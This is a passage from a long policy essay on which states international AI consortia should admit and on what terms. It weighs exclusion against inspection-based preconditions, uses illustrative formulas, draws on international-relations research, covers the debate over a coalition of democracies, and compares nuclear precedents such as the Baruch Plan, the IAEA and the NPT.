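# Which states to admit to international AI consortia, and on what terms

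## What an AI consortium is and how its membership is decided

An AI consortium is a standing arrangement through which several states jointly develop, obtain, test or supply artificial intelligence. Governments are interested in consortia because the most capable systems, called frontier models, come from very few places. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. A government outside the two leading countries can rent foreign models, use openly released ones, or work with other governments. In the autumn of 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called on like-minded countries to form coalitions to build and govern AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Any such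 coalition has to decide which states may join and what they must accept first.

### What states can do together

The most ambitious consortia would build frontier models. Abecassis and colleagues propose one for "AI bridge powers", meaning states with substantial talent, data and computing power but without the scale to stay at the frontier alone. They roughly project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost more than $20 billion, up from $3 billion. They doubt that any single bridge power could sustain this spending.

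States can also share access to models that companies have already built, or study safety together. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks, have an international network. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) lists its members as the institutes or equivalents of nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European AI Office. Other consortia secure the inputs to AI, such as chips and minerals. Pax Silica is a US-led coalition to strengthen AI supply chains, and *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports new American initiatives in June 2026 to enlarge it.

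Many international bodies in AI only write rules or principles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, adopted AI principles in 2019. The G7 followed with a code of conduct in 2023, and the Council of Europe with a treaty in 2024. However, Natorski (2025) observes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states take an active and continuous part in the most significant cooperation on AI governance.

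Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, draw the same line between developing or spreading technology and making or enforcing rules. The authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, sketch four institutions that states could create:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to reach a shared scientific view of AI's opportunities and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
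- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international safety standards, help states put them into practice and perhaps monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop cutting-edge AI and distribute it internationally.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and model access to work on technical safety at large scale, on the pattern of CERN, the European physics laboratory.

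Only the Collaborative and the Safety Project are AI consortia. This matters for admission because a state that joins a consortium in bad faith may leave with a working technology, whereas in a rule-writing body it can water down the text or ignore it afterwards. Rule-writing bodies also have more reason to admit difficult states. Ho and colleagues think it may be important for governance to apply to every country, particularly those whose firms are at the frontier.

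Some plans combine joint research with the enforcement of restrictions. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals, treats these and the distribution of benefits as three separate models. But it also describes joint research projects that would stop everyone else from doing the same work, in effect giving member states a monopoly.

### The Frontier AI Collaborative and its dilemma

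Ho and colleagues imagine the Collaborative as a partnership between governments and companies. Because frontier development is so expensive, the Collaborative might buy access from existing developers or fund their work. They cite as precedents Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poor countries, and the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

One purpose of the Collaborative would be to reach people whom the market serves badly. Private developers may build systems that lack a society's languages, don't suit its values, or cost more than it can pay. Fear of imitation may also lead them to restrict how closely outsiders can work with a model, which would block some socially useful applications. The Collaborative could pool money from member states and development programmes, commission suitable systems, price them fairly, and help with education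 and infrastructure. Ho and colleagues are cautious because the obstacles go far beyond access, and they do not know whether a Collaborative would do more for development than other ways of spending the money.

The other, more speculative purpose is political. States could offer membership, and the technology that comes with it, as a reward for joining a governance regime, such as one that regulates AI more strictly or restricts its military development. A neutral coalition with its own strong technology might also ease a race between great powers, because falling behind would do each of them less harm. The Collaborative could also use its models defensively, to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure, detect disinformation or monitor compliance with AI rules.

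Both purposes are difficult because AI is dual-use, meaning that the same technology serves civilian and military ends. A model that can find a flaw in a power grid's software so that engineers can fix it can also find the flaw for an attacker. Powerful models also spread easily. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them has the model. Even without the weights, a rival can sometimes imitate a model by training another on its answers. The Collaborative therefore has to spread powerful technology without spreading dangerous technology. This is hardest in its defensive work, because the systems that could protect others are the ones most open to misuse.

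Ho and colleagues want the Collaborative to have a clear mandate, members who understand the risks, and tight security, especially over the movement of weights. They add, in a single sentence, that it may also be necessary to exclude states that are likely to want AI for non-peaceful uses, or to make participation in a governance regime a precondition of membership. They do not name such states, say who would identify them, or specify what the regime would require. They consider it unclear whether the political purpose is viable.

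The Safety Project faces a milder version of this problem. Its researchers would need access to advanced models and might copy them, so Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership and limiting who in the project can see which information. In the long run, though, they want broad membership, because otherwise developers elsewhere may not recognise or use the research.

### Two ways to screen members

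Exclusion means refusing, suspending or expelling a state because of what it is or what others expect it to do. A governance precondition is a rule or form of oversight that a state must accept before it joins or receives benefits. An excluded state may have no way to change the members' forecast of its behaviour, whereas a state facing a precondition can qualify by its own action, such as passing a law or opening its computing centres to inspectors. The members then depend on that action being genuine and on their ability to check it.

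A consortium can choose members by judging what kind of states they are or by setting conditions for entry, but in practice these methods overlap. A condition that a government could never accept excludes it as surely as a blacklist would. Some membership rules also use both methods. Article 4 of the United Nations Charter opens membership to "peace-loving" states beyond the original members, which calls for a judgement about character, and requires them to accept the Charter's obligations as a precondition. The organisation itself judges whether an applicant is able and willing to carry out those obligations.

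### What a membership rule has to settle

The Charter's chapter on membership runs to four short articles, and most of the decisions that an AI consortium faces are already in it.

Membership starts with the founders. Article 3 of the UN Charter gives original membership to the states that took part in the San Francisco conference, or had signed an earlier wartime declaration, and then signed and ratified the Charter. Founders help write the rules that later members must accept, so the choice of founders tends to shape later choices. In the partnership proposed by Abecassis and colleagues, for example, the founders would decide whether to license its models, run them centrally or release them openly. Proposals for AI disagree sharply about who the founders should be. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* would start with the United States, the United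 Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus states essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most tasks.) The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would restrain AI rather than build it, would make the United States and China the first members of its governing council. Other states with power or leverage over AI might join them later.

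Some scholars covered in the Institute for Law & AI's review want like-minded states to found a research hub and eventually open it to all states, while others want every UN member included from the start to lower the risk of conflict. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a small group can make decisions more easily, but warn that it may have more trouble enlisting other countries later.

Accession is the procedure by which a state joins after the founding. At the UN, the General Assembly admits new members, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers several ways to run a joint AI project, including consensus and a system like the International Monetary Fund's, in which bigger contributors have more votes. It treats as more likely an arrangement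 in which the US government makes the decisions and only notifies or consults its partners. Applied to accession, consensus would let any existing member veto a newcomer, weighted voting would give the biggest contributors the most influence over who joins, and the US-led arrangement would leave the decision to the US government.

The conditions applicants must accept vary just as much. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, classified fifteen AI bodies and instruments by how they admit members. Four had a values test, meaning an entry condition tied to democracy, human rights or another political commitment. Four were open to any state. The rest admitted by region, by capability or as an ordinary club. The paper comes mostly from researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who scored the cases themselves, but the entry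 rules are public and the counts are easy to check. Under a values test, admission depends on what kind of state is applying, whereas a governance precondition can be limited to conduct. The distinction has some practical importance because states with different political systems can want the same controls on AI. When 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models in autumn 2026, as Chatham House noted, the signatories included Australia and Canada but also Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

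A consortium can have tiers of membership, each with different votes, access or duties. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* discusses associate and observer members, and suggests testing these roles in fixed-term working groups. Abecassis and colleagues foresee a range from founding members to research partners, partly because some knowledge would be too sensitive to share with everyone. A lower tier can be a step towards full membership or a permanent lesser status, depending on whether the rules let states move up.

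A consortium also needs a way to deal with members that break the rules. The UN Charter allows the General Assembly, on the Security Council's recommendation, to suspend a state against which the Council has taken enforcement action and to expel one that has persistently violated the Charter's principles. An AI consortium could take the lighter approach of tying benefits to good standing, meaning that a state keeps the rules. Access without such a rule is fragile. In 2026 the American developer Anthropic extended its most advanced model, Mythos, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign access (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). The administration later lifted the restriction, but the partners' access had depended on its permission from the start.

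A consortium can sell to the states that stay outside, share its research with them or ignore them. It can also put pressure on them. Ho and colleagues mention bans on AI imports from countries without an international safety certificate, much as states close their airspace to flights from uncertified jurisdictions. Membership of a rival body can also count against a state. The US State Department has said that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while taking a substantive part in initiatives with a competing vision, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. By then, Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) within about three weeks.

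### Breadth, legitimacy and the outside option

A consortium's breadth depends on how many states take part and how much they differ, so thirty close allies form a narrower group than thirty dissimilar states. Its legitimacy is the extent to which members and outsiders accept its right to make its decisions. Breadth usually increases legitimacy but slows the consortium's work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares possible groups for setting AI standards. It rates the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, a fairly small set of like-minded states, high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. Ho and colleagues favor broad membership where lasting consensus matters and smaller groups for urgent risks.

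How much a consortium can demand of an applicant depends on the applicant's outside option, the best result it can get without joining. Abecassis and colleagues compare three alternatives for a bridge power. It can import closed models, whose suppliers may cut it off. It can adopt open models, which they estimate trail the best closed ones by more than six months. Or it can fund a national champion that duplicates what its neighbours are building. Because they are arguing for a partnership, they have reason to make these options look worse, and elsewhere in the memo they put the lag of some open models at only three months.

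Winter-Levy and co-authors call the gap between the best AI systems and the cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". The larger this premium is, the more a state loses without access, and the stricter the conditions a consortium with frontier models can set without driving applicants away. A competing consortium weakens this leverage, because a state that both consortia want can refuse the stricter terms.

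### The seven cases

Three of the cases, nuclear technology, the satellite consortium Intelsat and CERN, provide the longest record of states admitting one another to a shared technology, and each has inspired a plan for AI. The other four cases concern AI itself. MAGIC is the hardest on outsiders, since it proposes one international laboratory and a ban on the most advanced work everywhere else. The AI safety summits and institutes raise the question of whether to admit China, which attended the first summit but does not belong to the institutes' network. Pax Silica admits trusted partners, while WAICO is open to any sovereign state. Both are recruiting at the same time, so some governments are comparing their terms directly.

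## Arguments for and against screening member states

The main argument for screening member states is that a consortium can't easily take back a powerful model after giving it to a state. The main argument against is that a state the consortium turns away can still act on its own. It still has scientists, a budget and an intelligence service, and the members have less influence over all three than before.

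### Weapons and theft

People inside a joint project could copy a model's weights, imitate the model using its answers, or learn enough about its design and training to build another, as Ho and colleagues note. Each new member brings more people who could do this, and a government that wants the model for weapons has a reason to ask them to. Refusing to admit that government closes its easiest route to the model.

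An excluded state can still hack the consortium or recruit a member's employees, and it has a stronger motive to do so than a state that receives the model legally. It can also train its own model. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost $10 million in four years, which many governments could afford. Exclusion therefore mostly delays a state's access to such a model. The delay may be valuable if the members use it well, for example to repair the security flaws that the model could find, but it is much less valuable if the excluded state is only months behind.

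Excluding a state also gives up the chance to inspect it. Members can agree to open their computing centres as a condition of access, but a consortium has no such right over outsiders, so excluding the most worrying countries would leave it knowing least about them. How much this matters depends on how well inspection would work. Large training runs need so much computing power that inspectors have a fair chance of finding them, and Ho and colleagues think automated monitoring might allow a close look without exposing state secrets. But they point out that negotiations over verification often fail, as they did for biological weapons. A diverted model is harder to find than a training run, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Inspection is therefore better at catching a member that secretly builds its own model than one that misuses the model it received.

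Members can often lower the risk by limiting each state's access rather than refusing any state admission. Researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities through an interface while the weights stay in one guarded place. Studying a model's inner workings requires the weights, though Ho and colleagues note that an older, less sensitive model may be enough. Members could give a state they only partly trust access to the interface only, though the risk of imitation would remain.

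### Quick agreement and outsiders who ignore it

States that see the problem the same way agree faster, which matters because a frontier model can be outdated within a year. A narrow group also does not have to make its rules vague enough for a reluctant state to sign.

States excluded from a consortium have not agreed to its rules. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) gives this as a practical reason for inclusive membership, since excluded states might evade or undermine the rules. However, many states that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, follow its standards because they think this serves their own interests. Some AI rules could spread in the same way. A government outside the consortium might well copy its tests for software that can attack power grids, to protect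 its own. It is much less likely to copy a limit on training that would leave it permanently behind the members.

### Access as a reward, and who judges

An offer of access can also persuade a state to accept rules it would otherwise refuse. Koremenos and co-authors call such offers side payments and give the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

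If membership depends on peaceful use, someone has to decide what counts as peaceful, and the founders are likely to be military users of AI themselves. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Scale AI, an American data company, received a $249 million deal with the US Department of Defense in 2022. If "non-peaceful" covers all military use, the United States would fail the test. If it covers only aggressive use, the founders will be tempted to call their own programmes defensive and a rival's aggressive, and both applicants and states that never applied would notice the double standard.

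A fairer alternative to screening states would be to bar every member, founders included, from using the consortium's models for weapons, and to have inspectors who don't answer to the founders check compliance. This rule would still burden members unequally, because a founder with its own frontier companies could build military systems on those companies' models, while a member without such companies would be giving up its only good option. Ho and colleagues suggest that access could reward states for agreeing to restrict military AI, but this avoids the problem only if the founders sign those agreements too.

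### When a state accepts and when members should admit it

Two inequalities help show how these considerations interact. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any state.

A state accepts a governance precondition if

value of membership − cost of the rules > outside option

Suppose a government values membership at 10, but the rules reduce that by 6 because it must accept inspections, lose secrecy and give up some military uses. Joining is then worth 4. The government joins if the best it can do alone is worth 2, but stays out if a rival consortium offers it something worth 5, as WAICO could.

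The members should admit the state if

v + qL′ > p(1 − d)L

Here v is what the state contributes, q is the chance that it does harm from outside the consortium, and L′ is the size of that harm. The terms on the other side are p, the chance that it misuses the technology from inside; L, the size of the harm from that misuse; and d, the share of misuse that inspection prevents.

Suppose v = 2, q = 0.2 and L′ = 30, so v + qL′ = 8. If p = 0.3 and L = 50, then pL = 15. Without inspection, the members should keep the state out, because 15 is greater than 8. If inspection prevents 60% of misuse, the 15 falls to 6 and they should admit the state. Admission becomes the better choice once inspection prevents more than about 47% of misuse.

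The left side generously assumes that joining ends the harm a state does from outside, but a member might go on spying or racing. If admission prevented none of that harm, the left side would be only 2, and inspection would have to stop about 87% of misuse for admission to make sense. People who disagree about admitting China to an AI project often disagree about this term, that is, about whether membership would change China's behaviour or only give it better technology.

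Inspection affects both inequalities because it protects the members but makes joining less valuable to the applicant. The consortium could win over the state with a rival offer of 5 by lightening the rules until they reduce the value of membership by only 4, which would make joining worth 6. But if the lighter inspection prevents only 40% of misuse, the expected harm rises to 9, and the members should no longer want the state. Without the rival offer, strict rules would have suited both sides. The consortium could instead keep strict inspection and raise the value of membership above 11, but sharing more powerful technology to do so may also raise L.

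The inequalities leave out how a decision about one state affects other states. Admitting one state may drive out another, and refusing one may persuade many others that the consortium is a bloc. The inequalities also treat p and q as fixed for each state, although a change of government can quickly alter both.

### What research on membership has found

Political scientists have studied who joins international organisations for decades, mostly in trade, security and the environment. Koremenos and co-authors start from the assumption that states design institutions deliberately to serve their own goals. They link features of a problem to features of the institution that states will build for it, and the other articles in the same journal issue test these links on cases. They call them conjectures because they did not formally derive them. Three concern membership:

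- The more a state stands to gain by cheating, the more restrictive membership will be. If a club can keep its benefits from outsiders, states have a reason to pay the price of entry. Enforcement in a large group can also punish the innocent, because members may have to suspend their cooperation with one another in order to hit back at one violator.
- Membership will be more restrictive when states are unsure what the others want. A costly entry requirement helps here, because a state that means to break the rules will not find it worth paying. The World Trade Organization makes applicants change their economic laws, and NATO makes them meet political and military requirements. When entry is cheap, joining tells the members nothing.
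- Membership will be more inclusive when states quarrel over who gains most. Between two rivals, one side's gain can look like the other's loss. With more states involved, this matters less, and there are more ways to compensate those who come off worse.

Advanced AI raises all of these problems, so the conjectures have conflicting implications for screening. The temptation to cheat and uncertainty about intentions matter most when a consortium shares model weights with its members. Disputes over gains matter more when it sells services or divides revenue.

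The idea of demanding entry requirements is also the best theoretical argument for preconditions over exclusion. Members don't have to predict what an applicant will do, because the applicant reveals something about itself by accepting the requirements. Koremenos and co-authors add that willingness to accept inspection is informative before the inspectors find anything. But this only works if the requirements are harder on a dishonest state than on an honest one. Passing an AI safety law is easy for both. Requiring states to open every military computing site would deter dishonest applicants, but also most honest ones.

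Many international organisations start small and expand, and *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that this can be a rational design. Suppose eleven states, ranked from most to least cooperative, must choose a single policy by majority vote. If all eleven found the organisation, the policy ends up where the sixth state wants it. If only the five most cooperative found it, the policy ends up where the third wants it, which is much more demanding. The founders can then admit other states as they become willing to accept that policy. An AI consortium designed this way would start with a few highly cooperative states and publish how others could join.

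Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that this result depends on everyone having the same policy. In the model, one state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each invited state. If any invited state refuses, bargaining continues with a new proposal. Once a treaty is in force, members punish a violator by temporarily returning to their old behaviour.

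Gilligan gives an example with five polluting states. Without a treaty, four would each emit 1 unit and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five reduces the total to about 2.2. If the dirtiest state stays out, the total is about 3.5, partly because that state pollutes more and partly because the other four cut less. The four emit about 1.5 between them, compared with 0.8 under the full treaty, where they cut more in exchange for the fifth state's cuts. The excluded state is better off outside, because it benefits from the others' cuts without making any of its own.

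Gilligan's model supports giving members different duties, such as heavy inspection for a state with huge computing centres and light reporting for one that only buys services. It gives weaker support for admitting every state to an AI consortium, because members in the model only restrain themselves and no state can use membership to obtain something dangerous. The result therefore fits a treaty that limits AI training much better than a project that shares model weights.

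Later work suggests that states do not always have to choose between broad membership and deep commitments. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider the idea of such a trade-off too simple, because an agreement can be deep in some respects and shallow in others. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off exists in a group's first agreement, because large groups start out wanting different things, but they expect it to be absent in follow-up agreements. If AI consortia behave like trade blocs, being selective matters most at the founding, and the founders lose less depth by expanding later.

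Accession rules affect how much an applicant will concede. Schneider and Urpelainen's (2012) *Accession Rules for International Institutions* presents a formal model in which giving every member a veto can benefit powerful states, even though it lets small members block an applicant until they are compensated. The applicant doesn't know how stubborn the small members are, so it can't work out the smallest reform that would get it in. To be safe, an applicant that wants membership badly enough will reform more than it might have needed to. The powerful members then get both an ambitious reform and a more legitimate procedure.

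Uncertainty about admission may encourage an applicant to reform, but only if it values membership. An applicant with a good offer from a rival consortium might withdraw instead. And if one member would veto the applicant whatever it did, the applicant has no reason to reform to gain admission.

Christina Davis argues in *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023) that many international organisations don't select members for good behaviour. Columbia SIPA's *Who Joins the Club?* gives a short account of the argument. Davis examined the organisations' founding charters, analysed statistically which states joined economic bodies, and added case studies of countries and organisations. A surprising number of the charters are vague about who qualifies, and few provide for expelling a member that breaks the rules. Geopolitical alignment, meaning a shared outlook on international security, strongly predicts membership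 in many of these bodies.

International organisations often admit aligned states on easier terms. Turkey was a founding member of the OECD in 1961, and Mexico joined in 1994 before it had completed its transition to democracy. Russia's application stalled over its banks and corruption, and the OECD ended it after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. American allies have also made fewer reforms than other states when joining the world trade regime. Davis finds this reasonable because states learn something about a partner's reliability from years of security cooperation, and friendly governments can trade a concession on tariffs for one on defence. However, favouring allies may lead an organisation to admit unqualified states and exclude qualified ones.

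A friendly state with poor computer security endangers a whole AI consortium, because a thief can take the model weights from whichever member guards them worst. But political alignment can change, and membership can bring states closer together. Japan left the League of Nations in the 1930s. After the Second World War, the United States sponsored its entry into the international financial institutions, the trade regime and eventually the OECD, which helped to tie it to its former enemies.

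### Four possible tests

A consortium that wants to keep out states with non-peaceful aims needs evidence of those aims. It could look at what a state declares, what it has done, how it is governed, or who its allies are.

Declared intent is the easiest criterion to test but also the easiest to fake, because any government can sign a promise of peaceful use. Even a sincere government may change its mind, since the same model can serve civilian and military purposes. A declaration still gives members agreed grounds for suspending a state that breaks it, but relying on one without inspection would be reckless.

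Past conduct is hard to fake, so members could look at whether a state has broken arms treaties, invaded a neighbour, stolen technology or passed on equipment it had promised to keep. But few states with strong militaries have spotless records, so the founders would have to decide which offences count, and they may punish conduct unrelated to the consortium's purpose. In 1989, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade halted talks on China's accession after the Tiananmen Square massacre, which was not a trade offence. China joined the agreement's successor, the World Trade Organization, in 2001, after negotiations that were among the longest and most demanding any applicant has faced. A bad record can therefore delay a state's entry without barring it for good, provided that members say what would count as improvement. For AI consortia, I expect narrow offences, such as breaking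 the terms on which a state received chips, to be the fairest criteria.

Alliance is a convenient criterion for membership because allies already share secrets and have much to lose by betraying each other. But it is a poor test of peaceful intent, since the purpose of an alliance is military, and it excludes neutral and non-aligned states that may be perfectly safe. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) want the United States to work with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI, but they do not confine cooperation to allies. The Hoover Institution's summary of their report lists three circles of cooperation: the core participants in coalition defence, the AI producers, and everyone else worried about the risks. Only the core has to consist of trusted military partners. As a leading producer, China would seem to belong in the second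 circle.

Regime type is the most contested of the four criteria, because using it means judging a state by how it governs itself. Its supporters are often concerned about power as well as misuse.

### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is one of the best-known advocates of a democratic lead in AI. In a January 2025 newspaper article, he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, predicted that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027 (Amodei and Pottinger 2025). They expected it to be able to complete tasks that take people months or years, including designing new weapons. They saw a chance for the incoming Trump administration to establish a historic advantage for "the U.S. and the free world". If AI can do this much, the leading country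 has a great deal of power over the others, and its promises matter less than its political system.

Anthropic took the same position in two scenarios for 2028 that it published in 2026. The company argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern it. It thinks democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid giving it up. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most important controllable factor in whether the Chinese Communist Party closes the gap. Anthropic also screens its own customers. In September 2025 it barred companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners have their headquarters in restricted regions such as China. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so these policies also suit its business.

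Some proposals for screening are milder. The philosopher William MacAskill would also prefer democratic founders, in a proposal modelled on Intelsat. Ho and colleagues, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, suggest that "aligned" countries may form governance clubs, but they do not define these countries as democracies. By their reasoning, governance may also have to reach China, which has frontier companies, so a club of like-minded states could begin cooperation but would not be enough on its own.

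Amodei's more recent proposals focus more on the models themselves. In June 2026 he called for governments to be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model if independent testers find an unacceptable risk. The tests would apply above a compute threshold and cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, calls this an important argument but still sees limits to a democratic coalition. A consortium could make passing such tests a condition of admission, and an authoritarian state could in principle pass them.

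Critics of the democratic coalition mostly attack the idea that one side can win an AI race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* disputes the zero-sum view that whoever first builds something like AGI will keep the advantage. Transformer reports that the Biden administration restricted chips and expertise partly because of a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. That belief, if right, would justify accepting a much narrower and less legitimate coalition for a small lead, but if rivals can catch up within months, excluding them gains the members little and leaves them with a hostile competitor.

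Regime type is also an imprecise predictor of how a state will behave. Democracies fight wars, and some authoritarian governments have good reasons to want safe AI. A member may stop being a democracy after it has received the model weights, and expelling it would not recover them. If the worry is that authoritarian members will obstruct the organisation, majority voting may be a gentler remedy than exclusion. *Democratic memberships in international organizations* found that majority voting reduces the power of autocracies to block reforms that open organisations to outside scrutiny and participation. Voting rules cannot stop a member from copying a model, though.

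The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, warns that if a Chinese laboratory lost control of an advanced model, the consequences could reach democracies too. A coalition of democracies could not handle that danger alone. The think tank therefore urged the United States and China to use their September talks to share concerns about loss of control and start discussing how both could slow the pace of development, though it did not expect a treaty. Such talks don't require either government to hand over a model, so a consortium could refuse China access to its weights while its members negotiated with Beijing about the risks. The refusal might make those negotiations harder, especially if the members justified it by China's form of government rather than something China could change.

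## Nuclear technology: access in exchange for inspections

Nuclear technology is the longest-running test of making access conditional on governance requirements. Since 1970 most of the world's states have accepted international inspections of their nuclear plants in return for being able to buy reactors and fuel. The United States had first proposed a more ambitious arrangement.

### The Baruch Plan

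In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan for international control. An American government study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, had concluded that atomic energy and atomic weapons depend on the same industry and technology. Baruch therefore proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with uranium mining, and inspect the rest (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Once this system worked and had penalties for cheating, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

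The Soviet Union, which had already begun its own bomb programme, would have had to admit inspectors before the United States gave up any weapons. It would also have lost its Security Council veto over punishment for violations. Kihss (1946), who covered the talks as a reporter, wrote that Baruch insisted no nation should have such a veto.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the steps in the opposite order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled that Gromyko had proposed banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks. Neither side gave way. At the end of December the commission approved the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it was dead by early 1947. In terms of the formula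 in the previous section, the Soviet Union's outside option was to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, and the plan offered it nothing of equal value.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how AI researchers have used this history and finds that they mostly draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan's failure. One is that a rival will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in another country's technological lead. A consortium that asked China to open its computing centres to inspectors while American laboratories carried on as before would repeat the Baruch Plan's order of steps.

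### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

President Eisenhower made a very different offer in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. States could have nuclear technology of their own if they used it peacefully. In 1957, states created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to put this into practice. Its staff help member states with civilian nuclear technology and apply safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether a peaceful programme stays peaceful. *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* (Brown, 2012) describes the original aim as reducing the incentives to pursue nuclear weapons.

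A state does not have to give up nuclear weapons to join the IAEA, and India, Pakistan and Israel are all members. The early safeguards applied only to what a state received. Inspectors monitored an imported reactor or its fuel, but the state could run a plant of its own design without inspection.

American officials expected to gain influence by being the main supplier. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) quotes a 1957 National Security Council report that predicted American pre-eminence in peaceful nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards.

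The IAEA both promotes nuclear power and polices it. Roberts, assessing whether the agency's safeguards could cope with a growth in nuclear power, finds it unclear whether the agency should give priority to technical assistance, preventing military diversion or safety. He adds that conflicting goals sometimes make it slower to adopt better inspection tools. An AI consortium that sells models and also inspects its customers would have the same difficulty.

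### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The bargain works as follows:

1. The treaty divides its members by a date. Those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. They are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China.
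2. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.
3. These members also accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, whether they imported it or produced it.
4. In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that can supply it undertake to help. Suppliers may export nuclear material to states without weapons only under safeguards.
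5. The nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. They don't have to accept inspections, although all five have opened some civilian plants voluntarily.
6. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

Much of the inspectors' work is bookkeeping. A government reports how much nuclear material each plant holds, and the inspectors take measurements, check seals and review camera footage. For each plant they calculate:

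material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant opens the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. It should end with 1,020 kg. If inspectors measure only 1,018 kg, they have to judge whether measurement error could explain the missing 2 kg. The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a rough guide to how much missing material would matter.

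This method can't find a plant that the government never declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty, but after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981 it secretly acquired the technology to enrich uranium. Miller judges that it was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon when its programme was dismantled after the 1991 Gulf War. The CIA had been looking for the wrong thing, judging in 1983 that an Iraqi weapon by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can sign to give inspectors more information and wider access.

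When inspectors find a violation, the IAEA's board can report the state to the Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. Roberts doubts that the safeguards system can respond to a diversion quickly enough, and he sees no consensus on how to treat a country that may have broken the rules.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the NPT and called the test a peaceful explosion. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to require safeguards and a promise of peaceful use from buyers.

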